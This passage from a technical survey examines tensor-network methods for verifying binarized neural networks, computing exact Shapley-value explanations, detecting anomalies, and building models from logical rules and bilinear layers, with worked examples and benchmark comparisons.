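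Of the 960 robustness queries, 125 have no violating input and so need a proof. With a 500-second limit, the solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124. The best alternative with checkable proofs managed 77. Another solver answered 123 queries, but its checker could confirm only 67 of the proofs in time. Baluta and colleagues, who built the benchmark, used small networks with one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons and at most 51,410 parameters.

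Yang and colleagues also certify counts, but only approximate ones. Their counter adds random XOR constraints to the formula, each of which removes about half of the solutions. Once few solutions remain, the solver lists them all, and the counter doubles their number once for each constraint. For example, if 12 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 12 · 2²⁰, or about 12.6 million. With the settings in their experiments, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The certificate shows that the program carried out the procedure correctly, but an unlucky choice of random constraints can still put the estimate outside that range.

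With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Yang and colleagues obtained checked counts for 827 of the 960 queries, compared with 41 for the earlier certified method. Exact counting was much harder; GANAK finished 424 queries, and another exact counter finished none.

### How contraction might compare

No published test appears to compare tensor-network contraction with any of these tools on a trained neural network. Goessmann and colleagues demonstrate their entailment method on a 4 × 4 Sudoku. The table shows what contraction would have to compete with. The times come from different computers and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

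| Tool | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver, Jia and Rinard | Convolutional networks for digits and photographs | 0.015 to 0.18 seconds per image on average |
| Integer programming, Lazarus and Kochenderfer | Digit classifier with black and white pixels | About 0.2 seconds per image on average |
| Integer programming, Kim and Luedtke | Digit classifiers with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons | 431 of 445 queries within an hour, 25.5 seconds on average |
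| SAT solver with checked proofs, Yang and colleagues | One to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons | 124 of 125 proofs |
| Approximate counter with checked certificates, Yang and colleagues | The same | 827 of 960 counts |
| Exact counter GANAK, tested by Yang and colleagues | The same | 424 of 960 counts |

The existing tools closest to contraction compile a network into a decision diagram. Kim and Luedtke mention two programs that count the misclassified inputs near a given image, one by Shih and colleagues (2019) and one by Zhang and colleagues (2021). The second uses binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram can be rewritten as an exact tensor train, so counting its paths is equivalent to contracting that tensor train.

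Search tools are probably better than contraction for yes-or-no questions. They can stop at the first violation and skip large groups of inputs at once, while contraction computes a full count even though the question doesn't need one. Contraction is more promising for exact counting, because GANAK failed on more than half of the benchmark.

But even there, dense layers are a serious obstacle. For a layer of 50 neurons that share 100 inputs, the full joint table of running totals has about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If at most five pixels may change, no more than 79 million of these combinations can occur. A program could store only those, but it would be just as easy to run the network on all 79 million images. With up to 20 changed pixels, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ images, too many to run, and storing the combinations is practical only if the weights have some structure that keeps their number low.

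Rounding may change the last digits of a large count when we contract a basis encoding, but it can't turn a positive count into zero, which is useful for proofs. This is because the cores consist of zeros and ones, so the contraction only adds and multiplies non-negative whole numbers. The guarantee no longer holds if the cores contain negative numbers, as those of a compressed tensor train may. There could also be errors other than rounding, and a contraction program outputs only a number. To trust a zero as much as the proofs of Yang and colleagues, we would need a certificate that another program can check.

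### What a proof would cover

In verification by contraction, a result of zero proves that certain outputs never occur for certain inputs. It doesn't prove that the network reached its outputs by valid reasoning, or by steps that a person could follow. So although contraction can both run a network and decide entailment, it doesn't turn the network into a reasoning engine that gives a proof with every conclusion.

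The proof also applies only to the encoded model, which is usually a rounded one. Lazarus and Kochenderfer checked whether controllers for avoiding aircraft collisions had a simplified safety property. A binarized controller with 8-bit inputs had the property, but one they trained with full-precision inputs violated it. They warn that rounding the inputs can significantly change how a controller behaves.

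Leaving the model unrounded doesn't necessarily solve this, because exact verifiers for ordinary networks usually don't account for the rounding errors that occur when the network runs. Jia and Rinard cite earlier work that used these errors to find small input changes that fool networks an exact verifier had certified as robust. Binarized networks largely avoid the problem because their layers can work with whole numbers.

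Finally, a person has to write the property, and it may not express what they want. Our property of the XOR network only restricts when y may be 1, so a network that always outputs 0 also satisfies it. To rule this out, we would also have to forbid the output 0 when exactly one input is on. The omission is easy to notice with two inputs but much harder to notice with 784. Robustness has a similar gap. It only requires the label to stay the same near a chosen image, so a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

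Many properties have no agreed formal definition. Baluta and colleagues test fairness by counting how often a prediction stays the same when only a sensitive feature, such as gender, changes. They acknowledge that the right definition of fairness is under debate. Even if the count is exact, a network could do perfectly on this test and still treat men and women differently, by relying on other inputs correlated with gender.

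## Can the tensor form explain single predictions exactly?

A proof covers a whole set of inputs, but people often ask about a single one. A doctor may want to know why a network classified one heartbeat as abnormal. A common answer is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a game among its players, are a standard way to define these numbers. In machine learning they are usually called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

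### Revealing the inputs one by one

Suppose we know the network but not its input, and someone reveals the input values one at a time. At first, our best guess for the output is its average over all possible inputs. We update the guess as we learn each value, and it equals the actual output once we know them all. The Shapley value of an input is how much the guess changes when we learn that input's value, averaged over all orders of revealing the inputs.

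Let V(S) be the average output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others are random. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φ_i = Σ over all sets S without i of |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S))

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Take XOR at the input (1, 0), where the output is 1, and let 0 and 1 be equally likely for each hidden input:

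| Revealed | nothing | x0 | x1 | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If we learn x0 first, the guess stays at 0.5 and then rises to 1 when we learn x1. If we learn x1 first, the whole rise comes when we learn x0. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.25. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and the average output, which here is 0.5.

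These attributions are correct, but they don't show how the network arrived at its output. A function that gives half a point if x0 is 1 and half a point if x1 is 0 has the same output as XOR at (1, 0), which is 1, and the same attribution of 0.25 for each input. But each input contributes to this function on its own, while in XOR, knowing one input without the other doesn't help predict the output. Shapley values also depend only on a network's outputs, so XOR built from three neurons and XOR built from four logic gates have the same Shapley values for every pair of input values.

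A related quantity, the Shapley interaction index, does distinguish the two functions. For two inputs it is V(both) − V(x0) − V(x1) + V(nothing), which is 0.5 for XOR and 0 for the half points.

Attributions also depend on how we assume the hidden inputs are distributed. If x0 is 1 in 90% of the data, V(x1) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the attributions for the same network and input become 0.05 for x0 and 0.45 for x1. Both the old and new attributions are exact under their respective assumptions.

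### Attribution as a contraction

The formula sums over exponentially many sets, and each V(S) is itself an average over many inputs. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, write all of this as one contraction. Each input gets a switch variable, which is 1 if we reveal the input and 0 if we hide it. The contraction has four parts:

- The model tensor holds the network's output for every input.
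- The distribution tensor holds the probability of every input, from which the hidden values come.
- Each input has a router, a small tensor of zeros and ones that passes on the actual value if the switch is 1 and the random value if it is 0.
- The weight tensor holds the fraction from the formula for every setting of the switches, with a plus sign if input i is revealed and a minus sign if it is hidden.

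For XOR and the input x0, the weights are −0.5 when neither input is revealed, 0.5 when only x0 is, −0.5 when only x1 is, and 0.5 when both are. Multiplying each weight by the matching value of V and adding the results gives −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, as before.

The weight tensor has an entry for every setting of the switches, but each weight depends only on how many inputs are revealed and whether i is among them. A chain of cores can therefore represent the tensor by keeping a running count, with bond dimension at most n².

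The model tensor is the difficult part. Shapley values add up to the output minus the average output, so you can calculate the average from them and the output. For a network with binary inputs and a binary output, multiplying that average by the number of possible inputs gives the number of inputs with output 1. For XOR, the Shapley values for an input with output 1 add up to 0.5, so the count is (1 − 0.5) · 4 = 2. Computing Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as counting the inputs with output 1, and Marzouk and colleagues conclude that it is #P-hard for general tensor networks.

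Explaining a prediction exactly becomes tractable if the model and the distribution are both tensor trains. All four parts of the calculation are then chains that follow the inputs in the same order, so we can merge the cores at each position into one. The result is another tensor train, whose bond dimension is at most n² times the product of the model's and the distribution's bond dimensions. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 if at least 50 of its 100 inputs are on can be written as a chain with 51 states. If the inputs are independent, computing one input's contribution takes at most about 5,000 states, because the chain only has to track the neuron's total and the number of revealed inputs. Using the formula directly would require summing over 2⁹⁹ sets.

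This computation also suits parallel hardware. Once we fix the input to be explained, the chain is a product of matrices, so we can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time. A hundred matrices become 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so seven rounds replace 99 steps. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size (the complexity class is NC²). However, their bound on the number of processors grows as n⁵ times the two bond dimensions. For our neuron that is about 5 × 10¹¹ processors, so the theorem shows only what is possible in principle.

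The same result holds for decision trees, ensembles of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks, because they all convert efficiently to tensor trains or sums of them. For a decision tree with yes/no answers, the chain has one state for each path that ends in "yes", and each core checks whether its input is compatible with each path. Several of these models already had exact SHAP algorithms. The tensor form adds the parallel speed and a wider choice of distributions for the hidden inputs, which can depend on each other, for example by following a Markov chain or the actual data set.

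Marzouk and colleagues use the "interventional" version of SHAP, which draws the hidden values independently of the revealed ones. If two inputs are always equal in the data, this version still runs the network on examples where they differ.

### Width and depth in binarized networks

Marzouk and colleagues then convert binarized networks to tensor trains. The simpler of their two constructions works like this:

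1. Give each neuron in the first hidden layer a counter for the inputs that match its weights. The counter stops at the neuron's threshold R, because the neuron is then certain to be on.
2. Move all W counters along the inputs together. Their joint state has up to (R + 1)^W values, which sets the bond dimension.
3. At the end of the chain, the joint state shows which of the W neurons are on. Run the rest of the network once for each of the 2^W possible patterns and store the outputs in a table.

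In the XOR network, the hidden neurons h1 and h2 have thresholds 1 and 2. Their counters have 2 · 3 = 6 joint states, three of which can occur after both inputs have been counted. The table gives output 0 if neither neuron is on, 1 if only h1 is on, and 0 if both are on.

The joint state is the same table of running totals that makes counting in a dense layer take so much computation, and it is why width matters more than depth. Each additional neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the number of states, while an additional layer only makes each run in step 3 a little longer. The later layers can be wide in this construction, because only their final output for each pattern goes into the table.

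The main theorem describes what happens when we limit different properties of the network:

| Property with a fixed limit | Difficulty of computing SHAP |
|---|---|
| Depth | Still #P-hard, even with one hidden layer |
| Width | Polynomial time, but the exponent can grow with the width |
| Width and thresholds | Polynomial time with an exponent that does not depend on either |

The proof for the first row uses the same kind of network that makes counting hard, with one hidden neuron for each clause of a logical formula. This network is shallow but can be very wide. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that width, rather than depth, is the main computational bottleneck for binarized networks.

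A polynomial algorithm can still be impractical. With 784 inputs, a threshold can be as high as 784, so three neurons can have up to 4.8 × 10⁸ joint states and ten can have up to 8.9 × 10²⁸. Training the network to have low thresholds reduces these counts, as it does in verification, but not enough for a layer of a hundred neurons. The theorem makes exact SHAP feasible for very narrow networks, but most binarized networks in the verification benchmarks are far wider.

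The hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular wide network may be easier. For instance, if each neuron takes its own separate inputs, a chain can finish one counter before it starts the next. The positive results require low precision. Marzouk and colleagues cite earlier proofs that SHAP is intractable even for a single neuron with binary inputs if it has full-precision weights and a smooth activation function. With full-precision weights, the number of possible running totals can double with every input.

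### Explaining a fitted copy

If a network is too wide for an exact conversion, we can fit a tensor network to its outputs and explain this surrogate instead. Attributions computed by contraction are exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the original network.

In *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025) build a tensor train from sample inputs called pivots. At each position in the chain, they cut the pivots and combine the left part of one with the right part of another. The network's outputs on these combinations form a matrix. Random projections shrink this matrix, a singular value decomposition determines the bond dimension, and solving a system of linear equations gives the core at that position. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and the computation it needs grows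 linearly with the number of inputs but with the cube of the number of pivots.

When the function was itself a small tensor train, in this case a random chain of 100 or 200 variables, the method typically recovered it to within rounding error using 35 pivots. For a smooth function from physics with no known exact form as a small tensor train, the typical relative error was 16% to 23% even with 100 pivots. Errors were often far smaller at the pivots than elsewhere, so testing only at the pivots would overstate the surrogate's accuracy.

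Neural networks were harder to copy. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden neurons to classify voice recordings as male or female, using 500 numbers per recording. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate, and the tensor trains fitted to them were 70% to 75% accurate. Ten rounds of further training to improve the tensor trains' accuracy raised it to 78% to 80%, but didn't necessarily bring them closer to the original networks. The method's stated aim is to approximate the distribution behind the data, even if the result differs considerably from the network.

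The "interpretability" in the title refers to a different test, in which the method rebuilt a known quantum state of up to 500 particles exactly from 14 pivots. A property of the state that physicists use to classify phases of matter could then be read from the cores. The test shows that a tensor train can give access to information that is hard to get from a neural network, but it doesn't explain any prediction.

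In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) fit a surrogate specifically for computing Shapley values. They study networks that predict properties of molecules, with each atom as an input. To hide an atom, they replace its features with average ones. For a molecule with 20 atoms, there are about a million ways to choose which atoms to hide, and the surrogate approximates the network's output for all of them. It has one core per atom, and two cores share an index if a chemical bond connects their atoms. Each molecule needs its own surrogate.

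Tensor contractions can compute the Shapley values without summing over every set of inputs. The method reveals each of the other inputs independently with probability t, computes the average effect of revealing input i, and averages that effect over all t from 0 to 1. In XOR, revealing x0 raises the average output by 0.5 if x1 is already revealed and by nothing otherwise. The average effect is therefore 0.5t, and its average over t is 0.25. With n inputs, the effect is always a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n points determine it. Each point takes a few contractions, and the computation they require grows exponentially with the treewidth of the molecule's graph, which is often small.

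If the surrogate's output is within ε of the network's for every set, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the correct one. For interactions among k inputs, the bound is 2^k · ε. But when there are many inputs, nobody can check every set. Heidari and Rabusseau measure the fit on a sample of sets held out of training, which is useful evidence but doesn't establish an ε that holds for every set.

On molecules small enough to compute the correct values, the surrogate's attributions closely matched them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 on one data set and 0.993 on another. (A similarity of 1 means that the two lists of numbers are proportional.) For pairs of atoms, the averages were 0.961 and 0.969. Because fitting the surrogate takes time, the method needed 197.8 seconds for a single query, compared with 11.6 for an existing method for such networks. For 100 queries about the same molecule,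 it needed 406.7 seconds, compared with 1,158.1 for the existing method.

Results on interactions were much weaker in an earlier study without a graph to follow. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025) fitted tree-shaped tensor networks as surrogates for a neural network trained on diabetes data, using inputs close to those being explained. The average cosine similarity was 0.994 for single inputs, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for triples. An established sampling method with 1,000 evaluations scored about the same on pairs (0.633) and triples (0.175), but took over a hundred times as long, not counting the time to fit the surrogate. The surrogate was therefore much less accurate for interactions, which are needed to tell XOR from a simple sum, than for single-input attributions.

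### Anomaly detectors that are tensor networks

If the tensor network is itself the model, there is no gap between surrogate and model. Most work of this kind concerns anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal data look like and flags data to which it assigns low probability. The chain of tensors assigns a number to each combination of feature values, and the square of this number, once normalised, is the combination's probability. Summing these probabilities over the other features gives the exact probability of one feature's value under the model, and fixing some features first gives exact conditional probabilities.

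Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024), in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, trained such a chain on logs from a security company. Of the 674,704 events in the logs, 1,007 belong to attacks. The detector flagged an average of 83.5% of the attack events, including some from every type of attack, and 1.39% of the harmless ones. If these rates held across all the logs, there would be about 11 false alarms for every attack event flagged, because attacks are so rare.

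To explain an alarm, an analyst looks for feature values with a low probability. For example, the file path of the program that started a process had an average probability of 0.87 in harmless events and 0.03 in attacks. The analyst can also fix one feature to see how that changes the probabilities of another, which in one case raised the probability of a value from 0.54 to 0.78.

Aizpurua and colleagues also write the probability of a whole event as the product of its features' separate probabilities. This is correct only if the features are independent, and the chain's main advantage is that it can represent dependent features. Suppose two binary features are always equal in normal data, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The event (1, 0) never occurs in normal data, but each of its values has a probability of 0.5, so neither looks unusual on its own. The conditional probability does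 reveal the problem, because the probability that the second feature is 0 when the first is 1 is zero.

In *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks*, Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer (2025) extended the method to continuous features and tree-shaped networks. They tested it on 4,998 heartbeats, 6,435 satellite image patches and 4,601 emails. The table gives the average score on data left out of training. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal sample, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

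| Model | Heartbeats | Satellite images | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor train | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Tree tensor network | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder (a neural network) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tensor networks detect anomalies about as well as the standard methods, although they have 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder and take more computation to train.

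There is less evidence for the explanations. For one abnormal heartbeat, the models marked a sharp spike and reversal at the end, which fits a known type of irregular heartbeat. For the satellite images, Hohenfeld and colleagues calculated how strongly the features in each pair depend on each other. The models showed a pattern that a separate statistical estimate also found in the normal samples, but not in the mixture of normal and abnormal samples used for training. This suggests that the models had learned the structure of the normal data. For one email, however, two explanations conflicted. The model's expected value for one suspicious feature, given the email's normal features, was itself outside that feature's usual range.

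These are individual examples and visual comparisons. Neither Hohenfeld and colleagues nor Aizpurua and colleagues score their explanations against known answers. Scoring them would require anomalies with a known cause, such as normal heartbeats with one stretch deliberately altered. We could then count how often the explanation identifies the right place.

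## What if a model is built from readable logical parts from the start?

Tensor trains that detect anomalies are tensor networks from the start, but training fills their cores with numbers that have no assigned meaning. Goessmann and colleagues propose Computation-Activation Networks, in which people choose the logical parts beforehand and training only sets the weights on them.

Such a model assigns a probability to every possible state of its variables. Its computation network consists of the basis encodings of functions that people have chosen, such as logical formulas or counts. Its activation network gives a weight of zero or more to each combination of values that these functions can take. If t(x) stands for the function values in state x, and w for the weight, then

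P(x) = w(t(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ over all states x of w(t(x))

Contracting the two parts together with the variables open gives the weight of every state. Contracting them with no open variables gives Z.

Suppose the variables are three coin tosses and the computation network counts the heads. The activation network is then a vector of four weights, and different weights turn the same computation network into different models:

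| Weights for 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Logic: there are at least two heads |
| (0.027, 0.063, 0.147, 0.343) | Probability: each toss lands heads with probability 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 0.147, 0.343) | Both: the same coin, given that there are at least two heads |

With weights of 0 and 1, the model rules out some states and makes the rest equally likely. With positive weights, every state is possible but some are likelier than others. In the mixed case, Z is 0.784, so the probability of three heads is 0.343/0.784 = 0.4375, and each of the three ways to get exactly two heads has a probability of 0.1875.

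No choice of weights can make heads-heads-tails more likely than tails-heads-heads, because both contain two heads. The model can't represent a distribution exactly unless each state's probability depends only on the values of the chosen functions.

In a Hybrid Logic Network, every chosen function is a yes/no formula with its own vector of two weights, one for "false" and one for "true". The vector (0, 1) makes the formula a strict rule, and (1, 0) forbids it. The vector (1, e^θ) makes it a soft rule, which multiplies the weight of every state that obeys it by e^θ. Richardson and Domingos had already attached weights to logical formulas in 2006 with Markov logic networks.

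### Two accounting rules and 20 records

Goessmann and colleagues illustrate this with a small example from accounting. A1 and A2 are 1 if there is a booking on account 1 or account 2, and F is 1 if the invoice has a certain feature. There are two rules:

- Exactly one of the accounts has a booking (A1 XOR A2). This rule is strict.
- If the invoice has the feature, the booking is on account 1 (F ⇒ A1). This rule is soft, because there are exceptions.

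The basis encodings of these two formulas form the computation network. The activation vectors are (0, 1) for the strict rule and (1, e^θ) for the soft one. Of the eight possible states, four break the strict rule and get weight 0. The others are:

| A1 | A2 | F | Weight | Probability after training | Records | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | e^θ | 0.3 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 |
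| 1 | 0 | 0 | e^θ | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | e^θ | 0.3 | 10 | 0.50 |

All 20 records obey the strict rule, and 18 of them (90%) obey the soft one. Training looks for the θ that makes the records most probable, which means minimising the average of −ln P(x) over the records. If μ is the share of records that obey each rule, this loss is

L(θ) = ln Z(θ) − Σ over the soft rules of μ · θ

(The paper prints the two terms with their signs reversed, and minimising that version would make the records less and less probable.) In the example, Z is 1 + 3e^θ, so the loss is ln(1 + 3e^θ) − 0.9θ. Its slope is

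3e^θ / (1 + 3e^θ) − 0.9

The fraction is the model's probability that the soft rule holds. The loss is therefore smallest when this probability equals the share of records that obey the rule. Setting the slope to zero gives 3e^θ = 9, so e^θ = 3 and θ = ln 3, or about 1.1. Z is then 10, which gives the probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

Goessmann and colleagues call their training method alternating moment matching. For each soft rule, it contracts the network with only that rule's truth value open and without the rule's own weight. This gives two numbers, the total weight τ(0) of the states that break the rule and the total weight τ(1) of those that obey it. The new weight is

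e^θ = μ / (1 − μ) · τ(0) / τ(1)

In the example, this is 9 · 1/3 = 3. One step is enough because there is only one soft rule.

With several soft rules, changing one weight also changes how often the other rules hold, so the method goes through the rules repeatedly. Suppose we add the soft rule "the booking is on account 1 only if the invoice has the feature" (A1 ⇒ F), which 95% of the records obey. The first rule's weight starts at 3, and the new rule then gets 8.1. The next round changes them to 4.24 and 8.50, and they settle at 4.25 and 8.5. According to Goessmann and colleagues, the method converges exactly when some Hybrid Logic Network matches all the shares in the data. Every update requires contracting the whole network, which they identify as the bottleneck. A large set of rules that share many variables would have the same problem with loops as a dense neural layer.

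### What the model entails with certainty

Goessmann and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that a Hybrid Logic Network gives a formula probability 1 exactly when the strict rules alone entail that formula. A soft rule only multiplies the weight of a state by a positive number, so it can make the state unlikely but never impossible. So we can check whether a conclusion is certain with the entailment test used for verification, without computing any probabilities.

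For example, the accounting model entails that A1, A2 and F are never all 1. Contracting the strict rule with the one-hot vectors for A1 = 1, A2 = 1 and F = 1 gives 0, because XOR is false when both accounts have a booking. The soft rule has a probability of only 0.9.

These conclusions are certain within the model, but the model may be wrong about the world. Moment matching treats a formula as strict whenever all the records obey it. If the soft rule really has exceptions in 10% of cases, a random sample of 20 records would contain no exceptions about 12% of the time. Training on such a sample would make the rule strict, and the model would assign exceptions zero probability. A person who knows accounting could read the rule and correct it.

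Conclusions that are only probable need more care. Of the 12 recorded invoices with the feature, 10 (83%) are booked on account 1, but the model gives 0.3/0.4 = 75%. For invoices without the feature, the model gives 50%, while the records show one in eight. This happens because "if F, then A1" counts as true whenever F is 0. The 90% therefore includes eight invoices to which an accountant would say the rule doesn't apply, and the model can match that percentage while being badly wrong about them.

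### The price of readable parts

The model is readable because people chose and named its parts before training. The hidden variable for the soft rule records whether an invoice obeys that rule, and training cannot change what the variable means. Researchers therefore don't have to work out its meaning afterwards, as they would for a trained neuron.

The tensor format alone does not provide this advantage. Someone could use a rounded neural network as the computation network and attach weights to its outputs. The encoding would be exact, but the hidden neurons would be as hard to interpret as before.

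Even with named rules, the weights need some interpretation. A weight of 3 means a state that obeys the rule is three times as probable as one that breaks it, if the two states agree on all the other rules. It doesn't mean the rule holds three times out of four. The weight also depends on the other rules in the model. In the earlier example, adding a rule raised it from 3 to 4.25.

Choosing the parts in advance makes the model less flexible. It must give the same probability to the three states that obey both original rules, although their shares of the records range from 5% to 50%. The added rule improves the fit, giving the four allowed states probabilities of 0.425, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.425. If we also add a soft rule consisting only of F, the model can match all four shares exactly. But it then has three adjustable weights, as many free numbers as a plain table of four probabilities that must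 add up to 1. With a hundred variables, adding a rule for every deviation would be infeasible.

Someone also has to supply the rules. Goessmann and colleagues suggest that large language models could translate descriptions in ordinary language into tensor networks, which would then do the reasoning exactly. They expect this to reduce the risk of hallucinations. Exact reasoning would prevent errors in the deduction, but not in the translation. If the language model wrote "at least one account" instead of "exactly one account", the contraction would still be exact, but it would apply the wrong rule and allow the state in which A1, A2 and F are all 1.

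The published examples don't show how well the approach works on problems where people now use neural networks. Goessmann and colleagues provide tnreason, an open-source Python library for building and contracting tensor networks, with message passing and moment matching included. Their appendix uses it for addition, a 4 × 4 Sudoku, the accounting rules and a five-variable model of student grades filled with random numbers. The demonstrations that accompany EnexaProject's *tnreason* also include Hybrid Logic Networks trained on data from DBpedia, a large collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia. None of these examples encodes a trained neural network. Goessmann and colleagues call combining readable parts with neural ones a promising direction, so this remains to be done.

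### Tensor Logic

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, also wants to bring logic and neural networks into one notation, but as a programming language. Its only kind of statement is an equation between tensors. Take the rule that a parent's ancestors are also the child's ancestors, and call the ancestor x, the parent y and the child z. Store each relation as a matrix whose rows and columns stand for people, with a 1 wherever the relation holds. The rule becomes

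Ancestor(x, z) = H(Σ over y of Ancestor(x, y) · Parent(y, z))

The sum counts the ways to reach a conclusion, so the step function H replaces every positive number with 1. For example, if x is an ancestor of both of z's parents, the sum is 2, but the relation should still contain a 1.

In a basis encoding, by contrast, a truth value is the state of a variable. A family of 1,972 people has about 3.9 million ordered pairs. Tensor Logic stores the ancestor relation as one matrix with an entry for each pair, and a single rule covers everyone. A direct encoding in yes/no variables would need a separate variable for each pair.

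But H is not a contraction, so a program with several such equations is generally not a single tensor network. The language also allows other nonlinear functions in place of H, so Domingos can write a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in about a dozen equations. The notation is compact, but the trained weights are the same numbers as before and no easier to read.

Domingos also proposes reasoning with embeddings, which represent each object by a list of numbers. The sum of several objects' embeddings is a single vector that represents the set. To test whether an object belongs to the set, we multiply its embedding with this vector entry by entry and add up the products. If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1, the result is close to 1 for members and 0 for others. The typical error is √(N/D) for N objects in the set and D numbers per embedding, or 0.1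 for 100 objects and 10,000 numbers. A similar method can store relations and rules.

If the embeddings are learned, similar objects have similar embeddings, so a conclusion about one partly carries over to the other. A temperature setting controls how much carries over. Domingos argues that reasoning at temperature zero is purely deductive and that the system won't hallucinate if the temperature is low enough. He also considers the system transparent, because a user can extract the intermediate conclusions at any point. His paper reports no experiments.

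*Implementing Tensor Logic* (Shah and Zadrozny, 2026) provides the first open-source implementation of tensor logic and tests it on Datalog, a logic language with limited expressive power. The test applied the ancestor rule to 1,972 people from the Bible with 1,727 parent-child links. The program found 33,945 ancestor relationships and stopped finding new ones after 74 rounds of matrix multiplication. This part uses only zeros and ones, and anyone can check a conclusion by following the links from parent to child.

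Shah and Zadrozny also trained embeddings on FB15k-237, a collection of facts about 14,541 entities. The model ranked all entities as possible answers to each question, and its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. It scored 0.307 on ordinary missing facts. In a separate test, they removed direct links between entities so that the model had to reach the answer by chaining two other relations. It scored 0.335, about what a system would get if it always ranked the correct answer third. A person can see which two relations the model chained, but each entity is a list of 256 learned numbers without names.

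## Can a network with continuous inputs be an exact tensor network?

Basis encodings work only if every number in the network has finitely many possible values. Polynomial architectures accept any real inputs, but they can only add and multiply, so they can't use ReLU or the other usual activation functions.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested doing this for large language models. These models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers pass information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP layers process each token's list of numbers separately. The MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, but an influential earlier analysis of transformers left them out because their activation functions made the mathematics intractable. Sharkey showed that one existing type of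 MLP layer, the bilinear layer, can be written using only linear operations and a tensor with three indices.

### From a layer to a tensor

A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two matrices, L and R, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix, D:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

The symbol ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product. If we write out the sums, output i is

y_i = Σ over h of D(i, h) · (Σ over j of L(h, j) · x_j) · (Σ over k of R(h, k) · x_k)

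Collecting everything that doesn't depend on the input gives

y_i = Σ over j and k of B(i, j, k) · x_j · x_k, where B(i, j, k) = Σ over h of D(i, h) · L(h, j) · R(h, k)

The tensor B describes the layer completely, for every possible input. Its formula is the CP format from the introduction, with the hidden variable h in the middle of the star and the matrices D, L and R around it. To run the layer, we contract B with two separate copies of x. (Sharing one node between j and k would force them to be equal and lose every product of two different inputs.)

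Here the index j runs over the inputs, and the value x_j is a number to multiply by. In a basis encoding, each input instead has its own index, which runs over the values that the input can take. For a 28 × 28 image, each output here has a 784 × 784 matrix with 614,656 entries, however many shades of grey a pixel can have. With 256 shades, a basis encoding of one on/off neuron, written as a single undivided tensor, has 2⁶²⁷³ entries.

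The tensor is so much smaller because a bilinear layer can only compute sums of products of two inputs. If we add a constant 1 to the inputs, the products include 1 · x_j and 1 · 1, so the layer can also have linear and constant terms.

### Eigenvectors as features

For a single output, B reduces to a matrix Q with entries Q(j, k). Since x_j · x_k equals x_k · x_j, only the sum of Q(j, k) and Q(k, j) affects the output, so we can make Q symmetric by replacing both entries with their average. The same works for any weighted sum of outputs, called an output direction, such as the one that raises a language model's score for a particular word. Its matrix is the same weighted sum of the outputs' matrices.

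An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other. If we call them v1, v2 and so on, give them length 1 and write λ1, λ2 and so on for their eigenvalues, the output becomes

y = λ1 · (v1 · x)² + λ2 · (v2 · x)² + …

Each term takes the dot product of the input with one eigenvector and squares it. No term combines different eigenvectors, so we can look at each term on its own and ignore those with tiny eigenvalues.

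Take the product y = x0 · x1. A layer with L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1 computes it. Its matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), or (0, ½) and (½, 0) after averaging. The eigenvalues are ½, with an eigenvector along (1, 1), and −½, with an eigenvector along (1, −1). Therefore

x0 · x1 = ¼(x0 + x1)² − ¼(x0 − x1)²

For the inputs 3 and 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The equation holds for all real numbers, so it requires no rounding.

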